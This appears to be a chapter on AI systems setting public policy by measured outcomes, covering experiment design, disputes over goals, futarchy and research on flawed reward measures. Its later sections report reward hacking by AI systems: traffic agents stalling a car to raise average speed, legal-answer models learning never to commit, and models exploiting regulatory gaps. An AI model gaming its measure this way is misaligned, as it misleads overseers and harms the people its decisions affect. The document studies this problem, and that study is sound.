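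A national policy has no comparison group. All 152 of England's upper-tier councils joined Troubled Families. If the government had kept a random half out of the programme, and results varied by 1 point as in this example, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.45 points or more. In practice the smallest detectable effect would be larger, because neighbouring councils share employers and recessions, so their results aren't fully independent.

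Waiting for more years of results helps less than adding regions, because successive years resemble each other and the economy changes in the meantime. Better data help more than waiting: if analysts use each region's history to predict its result, and this halves the unexplained variation, they need only 44 regions in each group.

Programmes that treat individuals are much easier to test. An experiment would need about 1,070 people in each group to detect the region's gain of 6 percentage points from job-search help. A region could enrol that many in a year, so an AI could learn a good deal about individual programmes while still knowing almost nothing about the effect of the budget as a whole.

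### People change the relation

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The Lucas critique resembles Goodhart's law but attributes the breakdown to people's expectations about what the government will do.

*Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) tells the standard story. For years, American unemployment had been low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. Milton Friedman predicted in 1968 that this would fail. Once workers expected inflation, they would demand higher wages, unemployment would return to its former level, and the central bank would need ever faster inflation to keep it below that level. The United States first got more inflation, then inflation and unemployment together.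 More data from before 1968 would not have revealed the problem, since the old correlation was strong.

Employers who think a wage subsidy will last three months may hurry to hire people. If they learn that it is permanent, they may stop hiring anyone who doesn't qualify for it. A successful pilot therefore doesn't guarantee that the permanent version will work.

Connecticut's drivers and courts also adapted, so the penalty drivers actually faced was milder than the official one. Before the crackdown, almost none of the state's licence suspensions were for driving while already suspended, but afterwards 4 to 6% were. Campbell and Ross found signs that courts acquitted more people accused of speeding, though this evidence was weaker.

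A prediction can also change people's behaviour and so affect the outcome it forecasts, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a group of job-seekers has a 50% chance of finding work with an adviser's help and 30% without it. An AI wrongly predicts 30%, so advisers spend their time on others, and 30% of the group find work, which makes the prediction look perfect. Developers who retrain the AI on these records will get the same prediction again, and the records will not show that help would have made a difference. Researchers call such a prediction performatively stable because it best fits the data its own use produces. A stable prediction can still lead to worse results than another would have.

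If an AI warns that a town is about to lose jobs and the region acts in time, the jobs stay and the warning looks mistaken. An AI scored on accuracy would learn not to give such warnings.

Spillovers can distort the results of even a proper experiment. Suppose 200 people are competing for the same vacancies and the region gives a random 100 of them placement help. Ten more of those 100 find work than would have without it, but eight of the jobs would otherwise have gone to the other 100. The employment rates of the two groups then differ by 18 percentage points, although only two more people have jobs. If an AI extended the scheme to everyone because of that gap, employment would rise by much less than 18 points.

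Comparing Connecticut with neighbouring states may instead have understated the effect of its crackdown because, as Campbell and Ross point out, the crackdown might also have slowed drivers in those states. Distant states would avoid this problem but differ more in weather and driving habits. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a study that accepted those differences and compared San Diego and Arizona, which had new driving laws, with El Paso, Texas, which had none. Deaths changed around the dates of the new laws in San Diego and Arizona but not in El Paso, which suggests that the laws worked.

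The region could also assign whole towns instead of individuals, so that most competition for jobs stays within one group. It would then have to count towns instead of people in the sample-size formula, and it probably has too few towns.

### One hypothesis and 73 teams

Even when the data are fixed, the estimate depends on who analyses them. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The organisers promised co-authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, so that no team would have a reason to prefer a striking result.

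The teams ran 1,253 statistical models that produced numerical estimates. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it.

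Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences using 107 features of the analyses and the teams, such as the countries included, the statistical method and the team members' experience. The design of the research accounted for 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the characteristics of the researchers for at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Researchers' expertise and prior opinions about immigration were not significantly related to their results.

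The teams began with the same data, so their choices must have produced most of the differences in their results. But the study shows that nobody could predict a result from a list of the main choices, presumably because many small decisions interacted in ways the list didn't capture. Choosing more expert or more neutral analysts would not have solved the problem here.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing more than one hypothesis. They could use two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and immigration might affect attitudes to pensions differently from attitudes to unemployment benefits. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect different questions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but say they aimed to imitate a common situation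 in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Governments are often in this situation when they ask whether a policy "worked".

The study used observational data. In a randomised experiment, analysts have fewer choices about which differences between groups to adjust for, so their results would probably vary less. They would still have to choose an outcome to measure.

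An AI could run all 1,253 models very quickly. If it reported only the most favourable result, its reward would measure how many models it had tried. For example, suppose a policy has no effect, and 1,000 defensible analyses give estimates that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The most favourable estimate will be about 0.65 points.

The AI could instead report the whole range. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes existing methods for doing so, including multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible versions of an analysis and shows how the results vary. AI would make this easy. But Breznau and colleagues warn that a range built by one team may miss choices that other teams would have made. In their own simulation, 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation, far more than their list explained among the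 real teams. A thousand analyses by copies of one AI may therefore agree more than they should.

### Experiments and their substitutes

Random assignment deals with confounders, the things that influence both the decision and the outcome. If a lottery decides who gets a programme, then motivation, local conditions and even causes nobody has thought of will differ between the groups only by chance. Random assignment doesn't prevent spillovers or make up for a small sample, but it would have settled much of the argument over Troubled Families. Councils decided which families started first, and those families were worse off on average than the ones still waiting. A lottery among eligible families would have made the matching unnecessary.

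A government that intends to include everyone can still randomise the starting dates, and regions that start later then serve as the comparison until their turn comes. The comparison should include only regions that haven't started yet. Suppose a programme raises employment by 2 points in its first year and by another 2 in its second, and region A starts a year before region B. In B's first year, employment rises by 2 points in both regions, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that the programme does nothing. Once the last region has started, there is nothing left to compare with, so analysts can't use a two-year roll-out to measure the programme's effect after five years.

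If only one region adopts a policy, analysts can build a synthetic comparison group from several others. Suppose an average with 60% weight on one region and 40% on another has closely followed employment in the adopting region for ten years. If employment in the adopting region diverges from that average after the policy begins, the gap estimates the policy's effect. The method needs a long history and comparison regions that the policy doesn't affect, and it fails if something else happens to the adopting region at the same time.

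Analysts can check whether a gap could be due to chance by pretending that each of the other regions adopted the policy and repeating the calculation. With 19 other regions, a region with no real effect has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap, provided nothing else sets it apart. Campbell and Ross had four comparison states, so the same chance would be 1 in 5.

The fourth remedy suits an AI particularly well because an AI that chooses between options with some randomness can record the probability of each choice. Analysts can later use those probabilities to correct for its tendency to choose certain options for certain people. In the next example, which is invented, an AI assigns 100 people with good job prospects and 100 with poor prospects to either job-search help or training. It chooses job-search help 80% of the time for people with good prospects and 20% of the time for people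 with poor prospects.

| Group and programme | Probability | People | In work | In work ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prospects, job-search help | 0.8 | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| Poor prospects, job-search help | 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Good prospects, training | 0.2 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| Poor prospects, training | 0.8 | 80 | 28 | 35 |

In the raw figures, 62% of the people in job-search help found work, against 43% of those in training. To correct for who was assigned to which programme, analysts divide the number in each group who found work under a programme by that group's probability of being assigned to it. This estimates how many would have found work if everyone in the group had received that programme. The estimated totals are 100 of 200 people for job-search help and 110 of 200 for training, so training does better by 5 percentage points. Analysts can use the same records to estimate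 how a different decision rule would have done, without trying it on anyone. They can also reuse the records years later, when long-term results arrive.

This method works only for options that the AI had some chance of choosing. If it never offers training to people with good prospects, the records can't show what training would have done for them. If it offers them training 1% of the time, each one who was offered it counts as 100 people, so a few who do well by luck can distort the estimate. The problem gets worse with a series of decisions. If the AI chooses between two policies for each region by coin toss every year for ten years, only about one region in 1,000 will have followed any particular sequence.

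### Where an AI could experiment, and where it could not

An AI can make a decision at random with a stated probability, such as a 70% chance of approving a grant, and store that probability with everything it knew at the time. Human officials can't say afterwards how likely they were to approve a grant. An AI can also apply the same rule in every office, whereas human caseworkers might quietly send the most deserving applicants to the better programme and spoil the experiment. Before each trial, it could file its forecast and planned analysis with the statistics office. Ministries could do this too, but for an AI that runs hundreds of small trials it would be routine.

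An AI rewarded on current figures has a reason not to experiment, because a fair test gives some people an option the AI expects to be worse. The region would have to require it to assign some options at random, or reward it for what it learns. An independent office should also make the random assignments and publish the results, since an AI that controls both could repeat a trial until it got a favorable result.

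The law can rule out an experiment. If a statute entitles every disabled person to a benefit, an AI can't withhold it from half of them to measure its effect. Rules on equal treatment may also forbid a government to treat similar people differently without a justification, and countries will differ on how far learning what works counts as one. A lottery is easiest to defend when there are fewer places than eligible applicants, because some applicants have to miss out anyway.

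Ethical limits can be stricter than legal ones. It would be hard to justify withholding help that good evidence already supports, or suspending drivers' licences at random. Residents can't easily opt out of the region's budget the way patients can decline to join a medical trial. The poorest people would also bear most of the risk from experiments on benefits and housing, because those experiments affect them most.

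The effects of the largest decisions are hard to isolate because these decisions apply to a whole country at once. A country has one interest rate, one exchange rate, one army and one constitution, so it can't try a different one on half its citizens. A small trial may also mislead, because a policy can have different effects when the whole country adopts it. If one town cuts its payroll tax, employers may move there from the next town, but they would have no such reason to move if every town made the same cut.

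An AI that relied on experiments would learn far more about reminder letters and course lengths than about taxation or housing. If it funded only what it had shown to work, it would shift money towards small programmes for individuals, whether or not they did the most good.

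## Disagreement about what counts as a good result

Even from a perfect experiment, the region would learn only what each policy does. People who accept the same estimates can still disagree about which outcomes count, how to weigh one against another, whose gains matter more and how much the future counts. Scoring an AI on results requires an answer to all four questions, and whoever picks the measure answers them, often without noticing.

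### What exact figures leave open

In an invented example, the region knows the exact effects of two programmes that cost €1 million each. The first puts 30 extra people in work. The second puts 20 extra people in work and cures 8 others of depression. If only employment counts, the first is better. Whether health should count too depends on what the employment budget is for, and the region can't settle that by collecting more data.

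If health does count, somebody has to weigh it against work. The second programme gives up 10 jobs for 8 recoveries, so it is better if a recovery is worth more than 1.25 jobs. The region might use a survey to estimate this ratio. If a job raises life satisfaction by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and a recovery raises it by 0.8, a recovery is worth 1.6 jobs and the second programme is better. But this assumes that life satisfaction is the right standard.

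*Counting What Counts* (2026), a United Nations report by an independent expert group, compares several ways of choosing weights. Statistical methods can derive them from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements involved. The Human Development Index, a UN ranking of countries, gives its dimensions equal weight, which is easy to explain but essentially arbitrary. Experts or the public can deliberate over the weights, but the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question. Weights based on people's own preferences, like those in the survey example, are hard to estimate.

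People can also disagree about how much weight to give future benefits. The choice between placement help and training depended on the discount factor, which matters far more over longer periods. A benefit 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only about 3% at 3.5%. Knowing a policy's effects exactly doesn't tell us which rate is right, and most of the people who will live with the result can't vote yet.

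### Two policies and four measures

Disagreement over whose gains matter more can be enough to reverse a ranking of policies. Suppose half the people in a country earn €60,000 a year and half earn €20,000. Everyone agrees that Policy A would raise the higher incomes by 3% and leave the lower ones unchanged, while Policy B would raise the higher incomes by 1% and the lower ones by 3%.

| Measure | Now | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
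|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | €40,000 | €40,900 | €40,600 | A |
| Average of log income | 10.453 | 10.468 | 10.473 | B |
| Average income × (1 − Gini) | €30,000 | €30,450 | €30,600 | B |
| Average income × (1 − share of the richest 1%) | €39,400 | €40,282 | €39,994 | A |

An extra euro adds the same amount to average income whoever receives it. With the logarithm, equal percentage gains count equally, so an extra euro counts three times as much for someone on €20,000 as for someone on €60,000. Choosing B over A costs each upper earner €1,200 and gives each lower earner €600. Anyone who thinks an extra euro is worth more than twice as much to the lower earner should therefore prefer B, and anyone who thinks it is worth less than that should prefer A.

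The last two rows adjust household income for inequality, using simple versions of an idea the UN group considered. The group lists several measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it, and the share of income that goes to the richest 1%. B ranks higher with the Gini coefficient, but A ranks higher with the top share because its gains go to the whole upper half and the richest 1% barely increase their share. So two people who both want inequality to count can still rank the policies differently.

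### Goods that are not results

People also judge a government by how it treats them. Due process gives them a chance to answer the case against them before an impartial decision-maker. Consent lets them refuse, and equal treatment means that people who are expensive to help don't get worse service. An AI scored only on results will treat all three as obstacles, except where they improve the results.

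Suppose the region must hold a hearing before it stops anyone's benefit. Each hearing costs €400, and one in 50 corrects a mistake that would have cost the person €10,000. A hearing prevents an average loss of €200, so an AI scored on these figures would recommend abolishing hearings. But the other 49 people also had a claim to be heard before they lost their income, and the calculation leaves that claim out.

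The usual reply is that the government can include such things in the goal. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson lets the "outcomes" that make up national welfare include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. If the region values being heard at €300, the average hearing is worth €500, so the AI keeps it.

The region then has to measure whether people have really been heard. A count of hearings doesn't distinguish a fair hearing from a five-minute formality, and a count of signed consent forms includes people who didn't freely agree because they would have lost their benefit by refusing. The UN group proposes two indicators for human rights: the share of people who report discrimination or harassment, and the share of women and girls who have suffered violence from a partner. It says its indicators give only a partial view. Some violations,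 such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", so the group also wants qualitative monitoring and strong institutional safeguards.

Even with a perfect measure, an AI that puts a value on a right would violate it whenever respecting it costs more than that value. If hearings came to cost €600, the AI would drop them after all. Telling the AI to minimise the number of unfair hearings would not be enough, since it might then deny one person a hearing to free staff for five others. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of goal a "utilitarianism of rights" in 1974, and contrasted it with treating rights as limits on what anyone may do. A legislature can impose such limits on an AI, but the AI then no longer governs by results alone.

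### When the measure replaces the goal

In ordinary Goodhart failures, the goal stays the same while the measure stops tracking it. But the people in charge may also change what they want. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how people with rich or still-developing values encounter a simplified version of them, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. He describes a couple on a European holiday who turned down an evening at the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

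Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began to rank them, the schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor local communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations, so most schools gave up such missions. The schools may only have been responding to incentives, but Nguyen thinks many of the students had adopted the ranking as their own aim.

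This can happen to governments too. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the committee behind the Human Development Index clearly warned that its ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments all over the world still became intent on improving their rank, although no reward depended on it.

Using a proxy isn't value capture as long as people still check it against their fuller goal. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop counting if they don't. The danger is greater in what Nguyen calls application capture, where people still describe their goal in the old words but judge success only by the metric. The region's officials might keep talking about lasting, decent work while settling every argument about a programme by its 13-week share. After a while, there may be nobody left who would notice the difference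 and complain.

Nguyen argues that large institutions can't avoid this by choosing a better metric, because they need figures that many offices can collect in the same way and add up. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so its size varied with the soil and only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator, but an acre of desert feeds fewer people than an acre of river valley.

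Still, a government needs a standard measure, like acres. If every job centre chose its own definition of decent work, the region couldn't compare them, and a failing centre could choose a definition that made it look successful. Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, and his argument is stronger against individuals and small communities who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values than against a ministry that uses them for comparison.

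A policy can also change the preferences people later use to judge it. Suppose residents of the region now rate both quick placement and training 6 out of 10. After ten years of quick placement, they would value steady pay more, and would rate placement 8 and training 5. After ten years of training, they would value interesting work more, and would rate training 8 and placement 4. Residents surveyed after ten years would therefore prefer whichever policy the region had chosen.

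Judging by today's preferences avoids this circle but rules out learning, since people sometimes come to appreciate a change they opposed. Using later preferences instead gives an AI a reason to shape them. An AI rewarded on satisfaction or votes could do well by lowering people's expectations, which may be easier than improving their lives. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system, the problem came from a poor forecast of how tastes would change. Even with a perfect forecast, the region would still have to decide whether to use people's tastes from before the policy or after it.

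### GDP and its alternatives

A government could try to settle these arguments by choosing a measure before an AI starts work. Many governments already treat GDP as the main sign of success. It is a single figure that countries publish every quarter and can compare. Hanson suggests in *Futarchy* that GDP may be good enough, because people in countries with high GDP tend to be better off. The United Nations experts, who want to supplement GDP rather than abolish it, agree that growth has paid for schools and health systems and indirectly helped to lengthen lives.

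The best objection is that GDP measures production, regardless of who benefits or what it uses up. GDP leaves out unpaid care for a relative and can rise when a forest is cleared. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi argued that official statistics should shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being and consider whether it can last. The UN experts cite Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020 but healthy life expectancy stagnated in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic.

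The experts propose a dashboard of 31 indicators, including household income, life satisfaction, loneliness, homicide, air quality and time spent on unpaid care. A dashboard shows losses that a single total could hide. Countries already collect much of the data, though several indicators arrive two to four years late.

But an AI can't maximise 31 numbers at once. If each indicator were independent and equally likely to favour either of two policies, the chance that one policy would win on all 31 would be about one in a billion. In practice somebody must decide how much weight each indicator gets, and the expert group could not agree on a headline figure. Governments were also divided in September 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. Negotiations on a General Assembly resolution were still to come.

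Wellbeing budgets are meant to connect such measures to spending. New Zealand introduced one in 2019. Its priorities included mental health and child poverty, and the government asked ministries to explain how their bids would serve them. This gives ministers a reason to fund work that adds little to GDP. But priorities this broad can justify almost any bid, and they don't show how much of one aim to give up for another.

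Britain has gone further towards a common unit. Treasury guidance published in 2021 values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000. A hypothetical scheme that raised the satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years would be worth about £1.3 million. An AI could maximise such a figure across every department. But people partly adapt to hardship, so their answers may understate what they have lost. The guidance also gives a rise from 2 to 3 the same value as a rise from 8 to 9.

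### Futarchy

Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

The market needs two sets of bets. In the first, traders buy and sell a contract that pays out according to national welfare if the proposal passes and refunds everyone if it fails. The second contract pays out in the same way if the proposal fails and refunds everyone if it passes. If the first trades at 62 and the second at 60, traders collectively expect more welfare with the proposal than without it.

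Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people already know to be bad, and that betting gives these people a reason to speak up, while those who know less lose money or stay out. Such markets have forecast well in other areas. Racetrack odds have improved on experts' predictions, orange juice futures have improved on official weather forecasts in Florida, and bets at Hewlett-Packard have improved on the company's own forecasts of printer sales. But those questions all had fairly prompt and undisputed answers, while questions about national welfare take longer to answer and the answers are disputed.

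*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that conditional markets reveal correlations rather than effects, so confounders can bias them too. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, welfare is 70 in a boom and 60 in a slump, and a subsidy has no effect. If the government adopts the subsidy in 80% of booms and 20% of slumps, expected welfare is 68 with it and 62 without it.

Letting market prices decide whether a proposal passes may not remove the problem. The proposal passes only if its price is high, and the price may be high because some traders have had good news about the economy. A government could avoid this by deciding a few proposals at random and cancelling all bets on the others, but it would sometimes have to adopt a policy that traders expected to be harmful.

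Futarchy also requires that voters can choose a measure without choosing a policy. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. In the income example, a market that forecast the effects perfectly would pick A if the measure were average income and B if it were average log income. Once people know this, those who want A will campaign for average income, and people will still be arguing about policy when they argue about the measure. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* lists the difficulty of defining welfare among the long-standing objections, along with manipulation and the power of rich traders.

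An AI that chose policies to raise a measure set by parliament would be much like futarchy with the AI in place of the speculators. Without traders, nobody could buy influence by betting. But if the AI had learned from records in which governments expanded programmes during booms, it could make the same mistake as the market, and there would be no more reason to trust its judgment about which measure to use.

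### From disputed goals to disputed evidence

People who lose the argument about the goal can still argue about the evidence. Critics call it "policy-based evidence making" when someone chooses a policy first and then looks for research to support it. Anne Glover, then chief scientific adviser at the European Commission, gave the imaginary example of a commissioner who decides over a weekend to ban credit cards because they lead to debt, and on Monday tells the director general to find the evidence.

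Suppose a ministry judges policies by average log income, and an official prefers A to B for reasons he would rather not defend in public. B wins only if it raises lower incomes by more than about 2%, so he can accept the measure and cite a study that puts the figure at 1.5%. If the ministry used average income, B's supporters would need a study showing that A raised upper incomes by less than 2%. Neither side has to falsify anything. Honest analysts can disagree as widely as Breznau and colleagues' 73 teams did, so a determined official can often find a study that supports the policy he prefers.

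In 2006 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said that ministers should not pick evidence selectively or commission research to justify a policy they had already agreed. It accepted that a government might have good reasons to act without evidence or even against it, but wanted ministers to say so openly. If a minister admits to preferring a policy because of who gains from it, opponents can at least debate that reason.

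AI makes that admission easier to avoid. The commissioner's staff might have needed months to assemble a case against credit cards, while a language model could draft one in minutes. Setting an AI's measure in law could also give people who dislike the goal but can't change it more reason to attack the estimates or the office that produces them.

One way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask each side, before a study begins, what result would change its mind. Someone who would switch to B if it raised lower incomes by 3% is arguing about the evidence, while someone who would still choose A if B raised them by 10% is arguing about whose gains matter, and another study won't settle that disagreement.

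## What AI systems learn from flawed measures of success

Even if a country agreed on its goals and on the evidence, an AI would still have to learn from some measure of success, and that measure would be flawed. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated economies, epidemics and roads, where they define both the measure and the goal, so they can check how well the AI's choices serve each. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used small neural networks and are now dated, but later work on language models has found similar behaviour in other tasks.

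### Simulated economies

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI to set income tax in a small simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather materials, trade and build houses, and the tax they pay is divided equally among them. The workers and the tax-setter both learn by reinforcement learning. Each worker's reward rises with income after tax and falls with effort, while the tax-setter's reward is a measure of welfare, such as productivity multiplied by equality. With four workers, the AI's taxes improved that measure by 12% over a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers learned to avoid tax.

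*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this ranking depends on the chosen welfare measure and on people doing nothing the model leaves out. A simulated worker can gather, trade or build, but can't emigrate or hire an accountant. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), says its authors do not endorse using what their AI learned to make actual policy.

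More recent projects use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for 100 simulated people. Another set of prompts gives these people different personas. Their skills never change, and they adjust their work instantly within each tax year. *TaxAgent* (2025) also has a language model set taxes, and it reports more equality with little loss of productivity.

Simulated people built from language models may not behave much like real people, however. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun of Karela Technologies, 2026) describes a simulated town, based on Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, and nearly two weeks later those agents still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent 3 to 4% of their windfall, while estimates for real households usually lie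 between 20% and 50%. An AI policymaker trained in this town would learn that cash payments do almost nothing for local shops.

Regmi and colleagues also found that their conclusions depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the richest agents were almost exactly those who had started richest, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings. After 26 weeks the correlation was 0.75, though only one run lasted that long. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome they measured, so AIs trained on different versions of the town could learn different economics.

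### A simulated pandemic

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated community of 1,000 people and a hospital with room for 10 critical patients. People go to work, school, shops and hair salons, and infect each other. An AI acts as the government and can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, which runs from 0 to 4. It receives test results, which contain errors, and the number of people in hospital, but not the true number of infections.

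Its daily reward is mainly

−0.4 × (patients above capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (level ÷ 4)^1.5

With 15 critical patients, the hospital is five over capacity, which lowers the AI's score by 0.2. A day at level 4, the strictest level of restrictions, lowers it by 0.1, about as much as leaving two or three critical patients without a bed. A day at level 2 lowers it by about 0.035. A small further penalty discourages frequent changes. Critical patients who have a bed don't affect the score, and the formula doesn't include deaths.

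In the simulator, the AI did better than a range of fixed strategies. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary, and say real policymakers would have to use actual economic costs. No community has put the AI's decisions into practice.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this simulator and three others to study what happens when the measure is slightly wrong. The others were a simulation of motorway traffic, a simulation of a diabetes patient who needs insulin, and the video game Riverraid. For each setting, the researchers wrote a "true" reward, which represents the goal, and one or more faulty versions. They trained AI systems on a faulty version and scored them on the true one. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000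 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Setting | Fault in the measure | Did larger models do worse on the true reward? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
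| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No | No |
| Video game | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine faults lowered the true reward as models grew, four of them abruptly. Wrong weights lowered it in only one case out of four, while measuring the wrong quantities, or measuring in only part of the road network, lowered it in four out of five. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that an AI drives whatever the measure omits to its lowest level.

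The second of the abrupt traffic cases is easy to follow. The AI controls a few cars that have to join a motorway full of simulated human drivers. The goal is short journeys, but the measure is the average speed of all cars. Smaller models merge and slow the other drivers a little. Larger models stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. To see why this scores well, suppose that 20 cars average 27 metres per second when everyone merges. If one car stops and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, although one driver never gets home. (These speeds are invented.)

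Some flaws in the measures did no harm. One measure rewarded a plane in a game for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models shot less but survived so much longer that they still scored more points. A few models, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and had nothing to shoot.

A "no" in the table applies only to larger models. When Pan and colleagues trained a model for longer on the measure that penalized jerky movement too lightly, its true reward rose and then fell. In a traffic case, more precise control of the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the measured reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic case, more frequent testing slightly lowered the true reward, because better information also helped the AI pursue the wrong target.

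In most cases the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated, even in models that had learned to exploit the difference between them. An official who checked for such a correlation between a measure and its goal would usually have found one.

The abrupt changes are a problem for anyone who buys an AI after a trial, because they occurred between models of different sizes. A ministry could test a small model, see steady improvement, and then upgrade to a larger one that behaves quite differently under the same measure. Pan and colleagues tried to catch such cases automatically by comparing each model's choices with those of a small model that people had checked. In the pandemic setting, three detectors gave a bad model a higher warning score than an acceptable one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector that reached 88% reached only 57% on one of the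 traffic tasks, and with just 13 pandemic models to judge, all these percentages are rough.

### Did the pandemic AI fail?

When the measure covered only health and the economy, the larger pandemic model imposed tight restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. The outbreak stayed small, so the model could relax the restrictions sooner. It did well on both parts of the measure, with low average intensive-care use and a low average level of restrictions.

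Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward also penalizes political trouble. Strict rules may provoke unrest when hospitals are nearly empty. Whether that outweighs the benefits depends on a weight the researchers chose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the larger model's decisions get harm scores of 10 for health, 10 for lost business and 15 for political trouble, while the smaller model's get 15, 15 and 5. Both total 35, so giving political trouble slightly less weight favors the larger model, and slightly more favors the smaller.

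A public health official might say that the hospitals were empty because the government had acted early, and that the public was making the thermostat mistake. But public opposition can also reflect the loss of something that matters in its own right, such as governing with people's consent. It has practical effects too, since people who see no reason for a rule may stop obeying it. In the simulator that Kompella and colleagues describe, each person has a fixed probability of breaking the rules, so an AI trained there can't learn that unpopular restrictions may stop working.

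The diabetes case raises the same doubt. The larger model kept the patient safer but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost of treatment, which might be what matters to a poor patient. At their prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger model used more than that for each visit it prevented, as many patients who could afford it would want. Leaving a driver on the slip road is harder to defend. So the experiments show fairly clearly that more capable systems can depart further from an intended goal, but two of the five failures are failures only for people who share the researchers' idea of that goal.

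### Reward hacking in language models

Today's language models learn partly from scores that people, other models or checking programs give their answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how these scores can fail. Early in training, a high score usually means a good answer. Under stronger optimisation, the model moves towards unusual answers, unlike most of those used to build the scorer, and some of these score well without being good. This rarely looks like a breakdown, because the model has learned to look good when someone evaluates it.

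In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model to answer legal questions, a task close to a policy adviser's work, and rewarded it for surface features of legal writing. Its answers became longer and fuller of citations and jargon, but they stopped committing to a conclusion and were correct no more often. This happened on every type of task, though less on one about consumer contracts, where the questions were already full of legal language. The paper also proves that if a reward counts only surface features and doesn't penalise noncommittal answers, the best-scoring strategy is never to commit. The study was small and written for a workshop, but it suggests that a ministry that scored its AI's briefings on thoroughness and balance could end up with an adviser that avoids being wrong by never recommending anything.

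*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit gaps in regulations without being told to, because doing so raises their reward. In the employment region, a training company's model could exploit gaps in the government's rules. The government's own model could also exploit gaps in the law, for example by meeting the wording of a legal minimum for support services without protecting the people it is meant to help.

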